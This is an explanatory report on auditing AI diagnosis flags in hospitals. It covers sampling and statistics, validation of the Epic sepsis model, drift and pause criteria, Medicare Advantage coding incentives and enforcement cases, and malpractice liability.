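| Contrary and missing data as prominent as the support | "eGFR 68 on September 20. No urine albumin test found." | Inference; Everett and colleagues' trial included contrary evidence but did not isolate its effect |
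| Three verdicts, none preselected, each with a one-line reason | Supported, unsupported or undetermined | Non-clinical experiments for considering why the AI may be wrong; inference for asking equally about acceptance |
| A second reader who cannot see the first verdict, for diagnoses with serious consequences | A request for review before the diagnosis enters the problem list | Inference; the sepsis program did not report how many wrong flags its nurses stopped |

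For urgent flags, the screen should show only the criteria and the data that contradict the flag, and the clinician can record the reason after treating the patient.

Before switching, the hospital can randomly assign clinicians to the old or the new screen and give both groups the same test flags. It should compare how many wrong flags each group accepts, how many correct flags it rejects and how many seconds it spends on each flag. If clinicians using the new screen accept half as many wrong flags but reject twice as many correct ones, the choice depends on the condition. For sepsis, missing a case is usually the worse error, but for a chronic diagnosis that can wait for another blood test, a wrong entry may do more harm than a delay.

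## Auditing a large number of flags

A compliance officer who has to account for thousands of flags can review only a sample. With a well-chosen sample, the officer can estimate how often the software is right and how often staff notice when it is wrong.

Suppose a hospital group's software raises 2,000 flags for stage 3 CKD in three months, one per patient, and clinicians accept 1,800 of them. The officer needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct, and the sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. The override rate, the share of flags that clinicians reject, is 10% here. It is the only one of the three measures that the officer can read directly from the audit log.

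### What a 90% acceptance rate can mean

Clinicians may accept 90% of flags because the flags are good or because nobody checks them. The acceptance rate depends on both the software and its users:

acceptance rate = PPV × share of correct flags accepted + (1 − PPV) × share of wrong flags accepted

Two hospitals could both have an acceptance rate of 90% even if their flags differed widely in accuracy. At one, 95% of flags might be correct, and clinicians might accept 94% of the correct flags and 14% of the wrong ones. At the other, only 60% might be correct, and clinicians might accept 92% of the correct flags and 87% of the wrong ones.

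The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things to monitor after launch. A change in the override rate is a good reason to investigate, but the officer has to review charts to find the cause.

### Drawing and reviewing the sample

1. **Define the population.** The officer specifies the condition, dates, sites and software version, and decides whether to count flags, patients or hospital stays. A tool that raises three flags per stay can look very different depending on the choice.
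2. **Sample accepted, rejected and unflagged records separately.** A random number generator should pick the records from a full list of each group. Complaints and memorable cases are useful leads, but they can't show how common an error is.
3. **Hide the flag.** Reviewers receive a claim, such as "this patient had stage 3 CKD on May 12", and the chart as it stood at that moment, as far as privacy rules allow. They should not see the flag, the clinician's response or any diagnosis that resulted from it. Records from all three groups should arrive in mixed order.
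4. **Use two reviewers and a tie-break.** Each applies the check for a single flag without seeing the other's verdict, and a third reviewer settles disagreements.
5. **Scale each result to the size of its group** before combining them.
6. **Compare sites and groups of patients.**

Hiding the flag from reviewers prevents them from anchoring on it. *Beyond Time Saved* similarly recommends that clinicians who use AI to draft notes write their own brief version of about 1 note in 20 before reading the AI's.

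The officer should also report how often the two reviewers agreed. If each called 18% of flags unsupported at random, they would still agree on about 70% of them (0.82² + 0.18²), so 80% agreement would be a poor result.

### From 150 charts to 1,800 flags

The officer draws 150 of the 1,800 accepted flags, and the reviewers find 27 unsupported, or 18%. If the sample is representative, about 324 accepted flags are unsupported. Another random sample would have given a somewhat different number, so the officer also needs a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one:

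(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of sampled flags found to be unsupported (0.18), n is the sample size (150), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 18.8% plus or minus 6.1 points, or about 12.7% to 24.9%. For 1,800 flags, that is roughly 230 to 450 unsupported ones. If the officer repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

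A larger sample narrows the range, but halving its width takes about four times as many charts. This table assumes that reviewers keep finding 18%:

| Accepted flags reviewed | Unsupported | 95% interval | Unsupported among all 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 27 | 12.7% to 24.9% | About 230 to 450 |
| 300 | 54 | 14.1% to 22.7% | About 250 to 410 |
| 600 | 108 | 15.1% to 21.3% | About 270 to 380 |

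The formula assumes a very large population. A sample of 600 is a third of all the accepted flags, so the last range should be almost a fifth narrower than the formula gives. A larger sample does not correct for biased sampling or for reviewers who misread the guideline.

The interval also doesn't account for flags that reviewers can't decide. If another 9 of the 150 were undetermined, the unsupported share could be from 18% to 24%, even before allowing for chance. The officer should report undetermined flags separately because they often indicate missing tests.

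To judge the clinicians, the officer also needs the rejected flags. Suppose reviewers check 100 of the 200 and find that 30 were in fact supported. Scaled up, the two samples give these estimates:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,476 | 324 | 1,800 |
| Rejected | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All flags | 1,536 | 464 | 2,000 |

The positive predictive value is about 77%. Clinicians accepted 96% of the correct flags but also 70% of the wrong ones (324 of 464), so their review stopped fewer than a third of the wrong flags. If the officer added the samples together, the result would be 97 unsupported flags in 250, or 39%. That is well above the correct estimate of 23%, because the sample includes half of the rejected flags but only a twelfth of the accepted ones.

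### Conditions the software missed

The officer also has 300 unflagged records reviewed, and none supports a diagnosis of stage 3 CKD. The software may still miss some patients. If 1% of all unflagged patients had the condition, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). When a sample contains no cases, the usual shortcut for the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of records, which gives 1% for 300 records and 0.1% for 3,000.

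Whether 1% is a lot depends on how many patients the software screened. With 20,000 unflagged patients, it could mean 200 missed cases and a sensitivity as low as 88% (1,536 ÷ 1,736). With 100,000, it could mean 1,000 missed cases and a sensitivity as low as 61%.

A targeted search usually takes less work than reviewing 3,000 random charts. For CKD, the officer can list every unflagged patient with two eGFRs below 60 more than 90 days apart and have all their charts reviewed. A smaller random sample of the remaining patients is still worthwhile because the search can fail in the same way as the software. Neither method can find patients who never had a kidney function test.

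The example involves 550 charts. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every chart, the audit would take about 183 hours of their combined time, plus time for tie-breaks. A hospital that doesn't have the staff time for this every quarter could do a full audit once a year and review a few dozen accepted flags each month.

### Comparing sites and groups of patients

An average of 18% can hide a serious problem at one site. Suppose the accepted flags come equally from three hospitals, and in a sample of 50 from each, 5, 6 and 16 are unsupported. The third hospital's rate is 32%, with an interval of about 21% to 46%, while the first hospital's is 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 21%. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The third hospital might use a different laboratory, a lower cut-off or less careful reviewers, and the officer can use the log to help find out which.

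The same comparison by age, sex, race or language needs enough charts in each group, so the officer may have to oversample small groups and scale the results afterwards. An officer who makes 20 comparisons should expect about one to look significant by chance. The officer should check a surprising result with a second sample from that group before drawing conclusions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Developers often use the AUROC to summarize the accuracy of a risk score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

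Outside researchers got worse results. In the 2021 evaluation, for example, about 88% of alerts were false. The meta-analysis later combined outside studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in individual studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

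One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model's output partly reflected what staff knew. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this and other problems and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers chose the cut-off at each site that would find 60% of sepsis cases:

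| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Epic's figures for the new version were also much closer to the outside results than its figures for the old one had been. Even so, at least 74% of the visits that the new version flagged at each site were false alarms. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

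MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate among patients without it produces many false alarms. A hospital therefore can't use a developer's AUROC to work out what share of its alerts will be false. It also can't copy another hospital's cut-off, since Michigan would find fewer than 60% of cases with Emory's cut-off of 37.

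The result also depends on what researchers count. If they count by hospital visit, staff would evaluate 4 to 8 alerts for each case of sepsis. If they count only sepsis that occurs within 12 hours after an alert, the number rises to between 21 and 35. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model found only about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70). It would have been difficult to warn early about these patients anyway, but a hospital should know that the score doesn't cover them.

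Wong and colleagues also point out that the alerts may have made the model look more accurate. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. The overall sepsis rate didn't change after the switch, so the effect was probably small. This problem is much larger in an audit of diagnosis flags. If the officer checks accepted flags against the problem list, nearly every flag will seem correct, because accepting it put the diagnosis there. Reviewers have to check the flags against the test results and original notes instead.

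Wong and colleagues found that accuracy across patient groups mostly varied with how common sepsis was, with no sign of a separate effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity. They compared the groups using the AUROC, which summarizes accuracy across all cut-offs, so a hospital still needs to check false alerts and missed cases in each group at its own cut-off.

### Drift and software updates

A tool's accuracy can drift, or change after launch, even if its software stays the same. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patients and earlier steps of care as causes. For example, if a laboratory switched to a creatinine test that read slightly higher, the CKD tool would flag more people with healthy kidneys.

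Some variation in measured performance is normal. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool with an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 19 weeks after launch, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. Suppose the officer samples another 150 accepted CKD flags after an update and finds 39 unsupported, or 26%, compared with 18% in the earlier sample. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the officer should review more flags before blaming the update.

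Updates are the easiest drift to catch because the hospital can know the date in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each update as a formal change, with criteria set beforehand, documented approval and the ability to return to the old version. Cut-offs need particular attention. Studies of the first Epic sepsis model used cut-offs of 5, 6 and 8, while the second version needed cut-offs of 14 to 37 to find 60% of cases. A hospital that installed the new version and kept a cut-off of 6 would have had far more alerts than it intended.

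The four health systems kept the old sepsis model running silently after the new one took over, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. A hospital can compare the old and new versions this way for any update, ideally before staff see the new version's flags. Reviewers can then focus on the records that only one version flagged.

### When to pause a tool

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends deciding in advance what should trigger retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool. But *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, still lists which metrics should trigger action as a question for future research. The triggers below are therefore suggestions, and each hospital has to choose its own limits.

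| Signal | First response | When to pause |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong flag contributes to serious harm, or a flag uses another patient's data | Look for other patients with the same error | Immediately, until the hospital knows the cause |
| The weekly number of flags doubles or halves | Check the version, the cut-off and the incoming data | If nobody can explain the change within a few days |
| Too many accepted flags are unsupported | Review a larger sample | If the whole 95% interval is above the hospital's limit |
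| One site or group of patients has a much higher error rate | Draw a second sample from it | If the second sample confirms the difference, for that site or group only |
| The override rate changes sharply | Find out whether the flags or the reviewers changed | Not for this reason alone |
| The developer updates the software without notice | Run the new version silently | Until it passes the hospital's tests |

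With a limit of 15%, the hospital would not yet pause the CKD flag, because the interval from the first 150 charts starts at 12.7%. If 600 charts gave the same 18%, the interval would start at 15.1% and the hospital would pause the flag. The hospital might reasonably pause a flag sooner if the diagnosis goes straight onto a bill.

Pausing can also do harm. Staff who rely on a sepsis alert may not notice that it has stopped, so the hospital must tell them and have another way of screening patients ready. The software can keep running without displaying flags, which gives the officer the data to decide when to display them again.

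### How many hospitals monitor their tools

Most US hospitals with predictive software say they monitor it, but many don't monitor all of it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these results from the federal survey of 2024:

| Type of evaluation | Any models | All or most models | Didn't know |
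|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023, and the share that checked for bias rose from 44%. Usually one person, often the chief information officer, answered the survey for the whole hospital. "Monitoring" could mean anything from a yearly look at alert counts to a blinded chart review. The systematic review that describes the COVID-19 tool reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored models at all, but this appears to be the federal figure for all or most models.

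Evidence from published projects is less encouraging. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen. Some studies may also have had oversight but not reported it. The finding doesn't contradict the survey, because an IT department can monitor a tool's accuracy without giving clinicians a formal role.

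Hospitals may also lack the means to test these systems. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems use AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. Without one, hospitals have difficulty running a new version silently or repeating a flag on a copied record.

Hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Billing was the fastest-growing use in the federal survey. Among hospitals with predictive software, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024.

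## Checking flags that increase payment

A wrong diagnosis can cost the public money even if it never changes the patient's care. The largest sums are in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, paid these insurers $494 billion in 2024, or 44% of all Medicare payments, according to *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), a report by the Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits HHS programs.

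### How one diagnosis changes a payment

CMS pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each patient, whatever the patient's care costs. To set the amount, CMS multiplies a base rate, which depends on the insurer's bid, by the patient's risk score. Age and sex determine part of the score, and diagnoses determine the rest. CMS groups diagnosis codes into categories of similar illnesses, and each category adds a number to the score. Within a group of related diseases, only the most serious category counts, but some combinations of illnesses raise the score further.

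In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), CMS sets two adjustments to the score. It divides the score by 1.079 to keep the average in traditional Medicare at 1. It then subtracts 5.9%, because private plans and traditional Medicare record diagnoses differently. One more diagnosis therefore adds:

extra payment per year = 12 × monthly base rate × category's number ÷ 1.079 × 0.941

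Suppose the base rate is $1,000 and stage 3 CKD adds 0.10 to the score (both numbers are invented). The diagnosis is then worth about $1,047 a year. In the audit of 1,800 accepted CKD flags, about 324 were unsupported. If all 324 patients were in Medicare Advantage and had no record of more serious kidney disease, the errors would cost about $339,000 a year. Actual sums can be larger. HHS OIG found that insurers received $477 million in 2021 for one type of stroke code in 240,401 patients, or about $1,986 each.

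Diagnoses from one year determine the next year's payments, so those from 2026 count for 2027. A chronic disease must be recorded again each year to keep counting, which is a reason to have software flag the same patient every January.

### Why software may search only for additions

Deleting an unsupported diagnosis reduces the payment by as much as adding a missing one increases it. Suppose a set of charts contains 30 missing CKD diagnoses and 45 unsupported ones. With the invented numbers above, software that searches only for missing diagnoses would bring the insurer about $31,000 a year, while software that searches for both would cost it about $16,000. Even if every diagnosis the first tool suggests is correct, the insurer would still be overpaid because nobody looked for the 45 unsupported ones.

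OIG has said the payment system gives insurers an incentive to submit unsupported diagnoses, according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group tops list of Medicare Advantage insurers receiving billions*. Doctors can share that incentive if their contract gives them part of the insurer's payment or if their bonus depends on that payment.

Insurers must correct both missing and wrong diagnoses. They can add a missing diagnosis only until January 31 of the year after the payment year, but they must delete a wrong one whenever they find the error, even after that deadline.

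### What makes a diagnosis payable

A diagnosis is payable only if the medical record of a face-to-face visit between the patient and a provider supports it. A video visit can count as face-to-face, but a phone call cannot. The Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* explains that for an outpatient visit, the condition must also have required or affected the patient's care, treatment or management at that visit.

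This test differs from the one in a clinical guideline, which asks whether the patient has the disease. A diagnosis can pass either test and fail the other:

| Case | Does the patient meet the clinical criteria? | Is the diagnosis payable? |
|---|---|---|
| Two eGFRs of 55 and 54 more than 90 days apart, but no clinician mentions kidney disease at a visit | Yes | No, because a laboratory result is not a clinician's diagnosis |
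| A doctor discusses confirmed CKD with the patient and changes a drug, by phone only | Yes | No, because there was no face-to-face visit |
| A patient had breast cancer removed four years ago and now has only yearly scans | Yes, at the time of the cancer | Not as active cancer; the correct code is a history of cancer, which adds nothing |
| A doctor writes "stage 3 CKD, stop ibuprofen" at a visit after only 70 days of low results | Not shown | It appears so from the note |

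The doctor's note about ibuprofen is the most likely to get past an auditor. US coding rules let a coder rely on a clinician's statement that a condition exists, so a reviewer who reads only that note would probably approve the code. But a complete note does not protect an insurer that knows the patient doesn't have the disease. So for each flag that affects payment, the auditor should record one verdict on the clinical criteria and another on the payment rules.

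### What the Inspector General warns against

On February 3, 2026, OIG published its first compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage insurers since 1999. Arnold & Porter's *Key Risk Areas for Medicare Advantage* (2026) lists practices the guidance describes as potentially abusive, including AI-generated prompts that encourage unsupported coding, failure to delete unsupported diagnoses, and misuse of chart reviews to raise risk scores. In a chart review, the insurer or its contractor searches existing records for diagnoses that nobody has submitted.

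*OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts*, from HCC Buddy, quotes the passage on asking physicians to add diagnoses through their record system, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms". OIG does not condemn every prompt in the guidance. A prompt can make the record more accurate if the doctor treated a patient's chronic kidney disease at the visit but forgot to record it.

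The guidance is voluntary and uses "should" rather than "must", but the government may refer to it in audits and enforcement (Kusserow, 2026, *OIG Issues New Medicare Advantage Compliance Program Guidance*). The law firm Frier Levitt advises physician groups and coding and analytics vendors to take the guidance seriously too, because OIG addresses everyone involved in risk adjustment. Deleting wrong codes and returning overpayments is not voluntary, because federal law requires it.

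### Why 90% is not a general error rate

In December 2023 OIG published a toolkit that shows insurers how the agency finds diagnoses likely to be wrong. RAAPID's *High-Risk Diagnosis Codes*, a blog post from a coding software company, reports that 4,081 of the 4,543 codes (90%) in the toolkit's eight diagnosis groups were unsupported. OIG's own summary, *Toolkit*, doesn't give that count. It puts the unsupported share at about 70% across OIG's audits of high-risk codes, with some codes above 90%. RAAPID says the figures differ because the 70% covers a wider set of audits.

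Both figures come from codes that OIG chose because they looked wrong. According to Sidley's *HHS-OIG Releases Medicare Advantage Toolkit to Guide Internal Auditing*, it used data mining and interviews with clinicians to decide what to look for. GuideWell's *Office of Inspector General Toolkit* (2024) quotes the resulting rules, which include:

- An acute stroke that appears on one physician's claim, with no stroke on any hospital claim that year.
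- A heart attack on one physician or outpatient claim, with no hospital admission for it within 60 days before or after.
- A blood clot diagnosis in a patient who received no blood thinner.
- A cancer diagnosis with no surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months before or after.

People with an acute stroke normally go to a hospital, so a stroke recorded only in a doctor's office is probably an old one. The 90% measures how well OIG's search works, not how often insurers' diagnoses are wrong.

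A broader sample gave a much lower rate. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Diagnosis Codes That CarePlus Health Plans, Inc* covered 200 patients with at least one diagnosis that affected payment. Their records did not support 446 of 1,656 disease categories, or 27%. The audit covered only one insurer for 2015, so this isn't a national rate either.

OIG's stroke audit of May 2026 also shows the effect of targeting. The records supported none of the 97 stroke codes in the sample, and OIG estimated overpayments of $462 million for 2021. But the audit covered only about 31% of the 773,999 patients with an acute stroke code. The search excluded most of the others because they had hospital records or more frequent entries.

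An unsupported code often refers to an illness the patient really had, but at an earlier date. According to ACDIS's *OIG audit finds unsupported stroke diagnoses may have led to millions*, the patient had had an earlier stroke in 68 of the 97 cases, the record contained no supporting evidence in 22, and the insurer could not find the record in four. A flagging tool that searches old notes for the word "stroke" could easily repeat the most common error by flagging a past stroke as a current one.

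### False Claims Act cases

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim or causes someone else to. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance of the truth, but not honest mistakes. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money recovered.

In January 2026, Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed to pay $556 million, the largest Medicare Advantage fraud settlement up to then, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not submitted, then sent doctors queries urging them to add these to the notes of past visits. Doctors often added them months after the visit, sometimes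 more than a year after, and many of the diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit.

The Justice Department also alleged that Kaiser set goals for individual doctors, linked bonuses to those goals, and ignored warnings from its physicians and compliance office. Two former employees had sued, and the whistleblowers' share of the settlement is $95 million. Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026) reports that Kaiser did not admit liability. The government's announcement does not mention AI.

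Other settlements concern similar conduct:

| Organization | Settlement | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Health and its coding contractor DxID | Up to $98 million, 2024 | Misuse of chart reviews to increase risk scores |
| Cigna | $172 million, 2023 | Unsupported diagnoses from chart reviews and home visits |
| Martin's Point Health Care | About $22.5 million, 2023 | Submission of unsupported diagnoses to increase payments |
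| Group Health Cooperative | About $6.4 million, 2020 | Submission of invalid diagnoses |

The Cigna case is the most relevant to one-way software because the government alleged that the company used chart reviews to add diagnoses but did not delete earlier ones that the same reviews failed to support. BC Advantage's *Diagnosing Danger* (2026) notes that the Martin's Point case did not involve generative AI. The Justice Department's *Medicare Advantage Provider to Pay $6.3 Million* describes the Group Health settlement. No court decided whether Cigna, Martin's Point, Group Health or Kaiser was liable.

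These cases therefore do not establish how courts would treat an AI prompt, though Kaiser's queries, sent by letter or message, did much of what on-screen flags do now. The Act still applies to a false claim however someone found the diagnosis, and an audit log could show that an organization knew its prompts were often wrong.

### Payment audits

CMS checks diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. It asks an insurer for the records behind a sample of patients' diagnoses and seeks repayment for those the records don't support. CMS was expanding these audits in June 2026, according to RISE's *OIG Estimates $462 Million in Medicare Advantage Overpayments*. The rules for calculating the repayment are in dispute. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down CMS's 2023 rule for projecting errors found in a sample to an insurer's whole contract. A compliance officer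 should check the state of that litigation before estimating what a failed audit would cost.

OIG also runs its own audits. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) describes a December 2025 audit and continuing disagreements over OIG's methods. OIG acknowledges that insurers usually object to its methods and recommendations, but they generally don't dispute its conclusions about the diagnoses.

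### Diagnoses found only by chart review

For 2027 payments, CMS will no longer count diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which do not identify the visit that produced the diagnosis. Of the 88.8 million unlinked records that insurers submitted in 2023, CMS could not match about 85% to any reported visit, even when it allowed the dates to differ by three days.

Most people who commented on the proposal opposed a blanket exclusion of these diagnoses. They argued that technical problems can prevent an insurer from linking a valid diagnosis to a visit. CMS replied that insurers must already report every service, even one that produces no bill. It made an exception for patients who switch insurers, because the new insurer may not have data from their earlier visits.

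Rajan (2026), in *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*, says that payments for January to June 2027 will still include these diagnoses. In July, CMS will stop including them and adjust the earlier payments. CMS planned to reissue its 2026 diagnosis reports to insurers in November, with the code "U" next to each diagnosis this rule excludes. Compliance officers can use that code to find the excluded diagnoses and check which tools or contractors produced them.

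Linked chart reviews still count. A link shows which visit a diagnosis supposedly came from, but not that the condition affected care at that visit. If a tool finds "CKD" in a two-year-old letter and attaches it to last month's appointment for a sprained ankle, the diagnosis is not payable even though the link is complete.

### Whether the tools find untreated illness

Supporters argue that these tools find illnesses doctors have overlooked, which is plausible because problem lists omit many relevant chronic conditions. Some missing diagnoses also cause underpayment. According to HealthPayerIntelligence, OIG recognizes that chart reviews and health risk assessments (checkups covering a patient's illnesses and needs) can help insurers whose patients need costlier care.

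Finding an illness helps the patient only if somebody treats or monitors it. Insurers received an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments and related chart reviews, according to the American Hospital Association's *OIG report finds insurers collected billions* (2024). No other visits, tests, procedures or supplies were recorded for those conditions. Home assessments and the chart reviews linked to them produced nearly two-thirds of that sum. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded that either the diagnoses were wrong or patients with serious illnesses weren't getting care.

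If the diagnoses were right, the tools found untreated illness that then stayed untreated. The $7.5 billion figure does not show which explanation is more common, because insurers' data may omit some care and the figure covers assessments and chart reviews in general, not AI tools specifically. HHS OIG recommended further limiting payment for diagnoses that appear only in home assessments or linked chart reviews, and auditing those diagnoses to validate them. CMS did not agree to either recommendation.

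A hospital can test whether a flag for chronic kidney disease improves care by introducing it first in a randomly chosen half of its clinics. It can then compare how many patients in each half get a confirmed diagnosis, a urine albumin test and suitable treatment. More diagnoses in the clinics with the flag, without more testing or treatment, would suggest that the flag mainly increases payment.

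### A two-way audit

An audit for payment errors can use the same random samples and blinded reviewers as an audit of clinical accuracy. It also has to include diagnoses that the software never questioned.

1. List every diagnosis that affected payment in the chosen year, whether or not a flag preceded it. Record its source, such as an ordinary visit, an addition after a query, a chart review or a home assessment.
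2. Draw random samples of accepted flags, of other recorded diagnoses, and of patients without the diagnosis.
3. Run a targeted search for likely errors, using OIG's published rules where they fit. For CKD, the search could list every patient with a stage 3 code who lacks two low eGFRs more than 90 days apart. Report its error rate separately from those of the random samples.
4. Hide the payment value of the diagnosis from reviewers, along with the flag, and have them give separate verdicts on the clinical criteria and the payment rules.
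5. Decide what to do with each code. If it fails the payment rules, the insurer must delete it, even if the patient has the disease. If only the clinical criteria are in doubt, ask the clinician a neutral question that does not mention payment. If a visit supports a diagnosis that nobody submitted, the insurer may add it.
6. Look for the same error in other patients and earlier years.
7. Report additions and deletions together, in numbers and dollars, and check whether patients with newly recorded diagnoses received any care for them.

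A hospital that finds a wrong code must tell the insurer, because only the insurer can delete the code from the data it sent to CMS. An audit that finds more additions than deletions isn't necessarily biased, since clinicians may have recorded too little. But an organization that reviews thousands of charts and deletes nothing should suspect its method. HHS OIG found errors in 252 of 300 targeted cases at Priority Health, a Michigan insurer, and even OIG's broader sample at CarePlus contained hundreds of errors.

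Some warning signs justify an audit before the next scheduled one:

- Doctors' pay, performance ratings or bonuses depend on how many suggested diagnoses they accept.
- The vendor earns more when the hospital or insurer records more diagnoses.
- Doctors must answer a prompt before they can close the visit, and accepting takes fewer clicks than rejecting.
- The software can suggest a new diagnosis but cannot question an old one.
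- Clinicians add diagnoses to notes weeks or months after the visit.
- A rejected suggestion returns at every visit or goes to another doctor until somebody accepts it.
- The tool flags conditions that raise payment much more often than equally serious ones that don't.
- Staff have complained about the prompts, and nobody has investigated.

An officer can find several of these in the audit log, for instance by comparing the time of each visit with the time of the accepted flag, or by counting how often one doctor accepted a diagnosis that another had rejected. Bonuses and vendor fees are not in the log, so the officer also needs the contracts and the doctors' pay plans.

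## Who answers for a wrong flag, and what must be corrected

More than one person may have to answer for a wrong flag. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. For a flag, they fall on different people:

| Responsibility | Who bears it | Who enforces it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
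| Legal liability | The clinician, the hospital and sometimes the developer | Courts, after a patient sues | Compensation |
| Professional duty | The clinician | State licensing boards | A reprimand, restrictions or loss of the license |
| Institutional governance | The hospital's leaders and committees | The hospital itself and its accreditor | New settings, new procedures or withdrawal of the tool |
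| Regulatory oversight | The developer for device software; the hospital or insurer for privacy, discrimination and billing | FDA, HHS and state authorities | Recalls, penalties or repayment |

Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for when nobody has clearly taken on these responsibilities or carries them out. This can happen even where the law is clear. For example, a hospital may be legally responsible for its software but have no employee whose job is to read the developer's error notices.

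### Malpractice law and the clinician's choice

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A flag is one of those circumstances, but it doesn't set the standard. Both sides usually call experts to testify about what such a clinician would have done.

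There seems to be no published US decision on whether a clinician was negligent to accept or reject an AI flag drawn from a patient's record, so lawyers reason from general rules. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen considered the possible combinations of right and wrong AI advice and concluded that a doctor is liable only if they departed from the standard of care and the patient was injured, whatever the AI recommended. On this view, the legally safest course for a doctor is to use AI to confirm standard care, even when the AI's unusual advice is better.

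Suppose the family doctor had accepted the October kidney flag and stopped a drug the patient needed, and the patient had become seriously ill. An expert would probably testify that a careful doctor would have checked the results and seen the eGFR of 68. The software's advice would then be a weak defense. A doctor who gave antibiotics after a wrong sepsis flag would have a stronger defense if the patient had a fever and low blood pressure, because treatment could have been reasonable on those signs alone. If the wrong diagnosis caused no injury, there is usually no malpractice claim, but the record and any bill still need correcting.

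A clinician who overrides a correct flag is not automatically negligent. The patient has to show that a careful clinician would have acted on what was known at the time, and that acting would probably have prevented the harm. Some states also allow compensation for losing a chance of recovery that was below 50%. A high false alarm rate helps the clinician's defense, since nobody can treat every patient an unreliable tool flags. It helps much less if the audit log shows that the clinician closed the alert within two seconds and never examined the patient.

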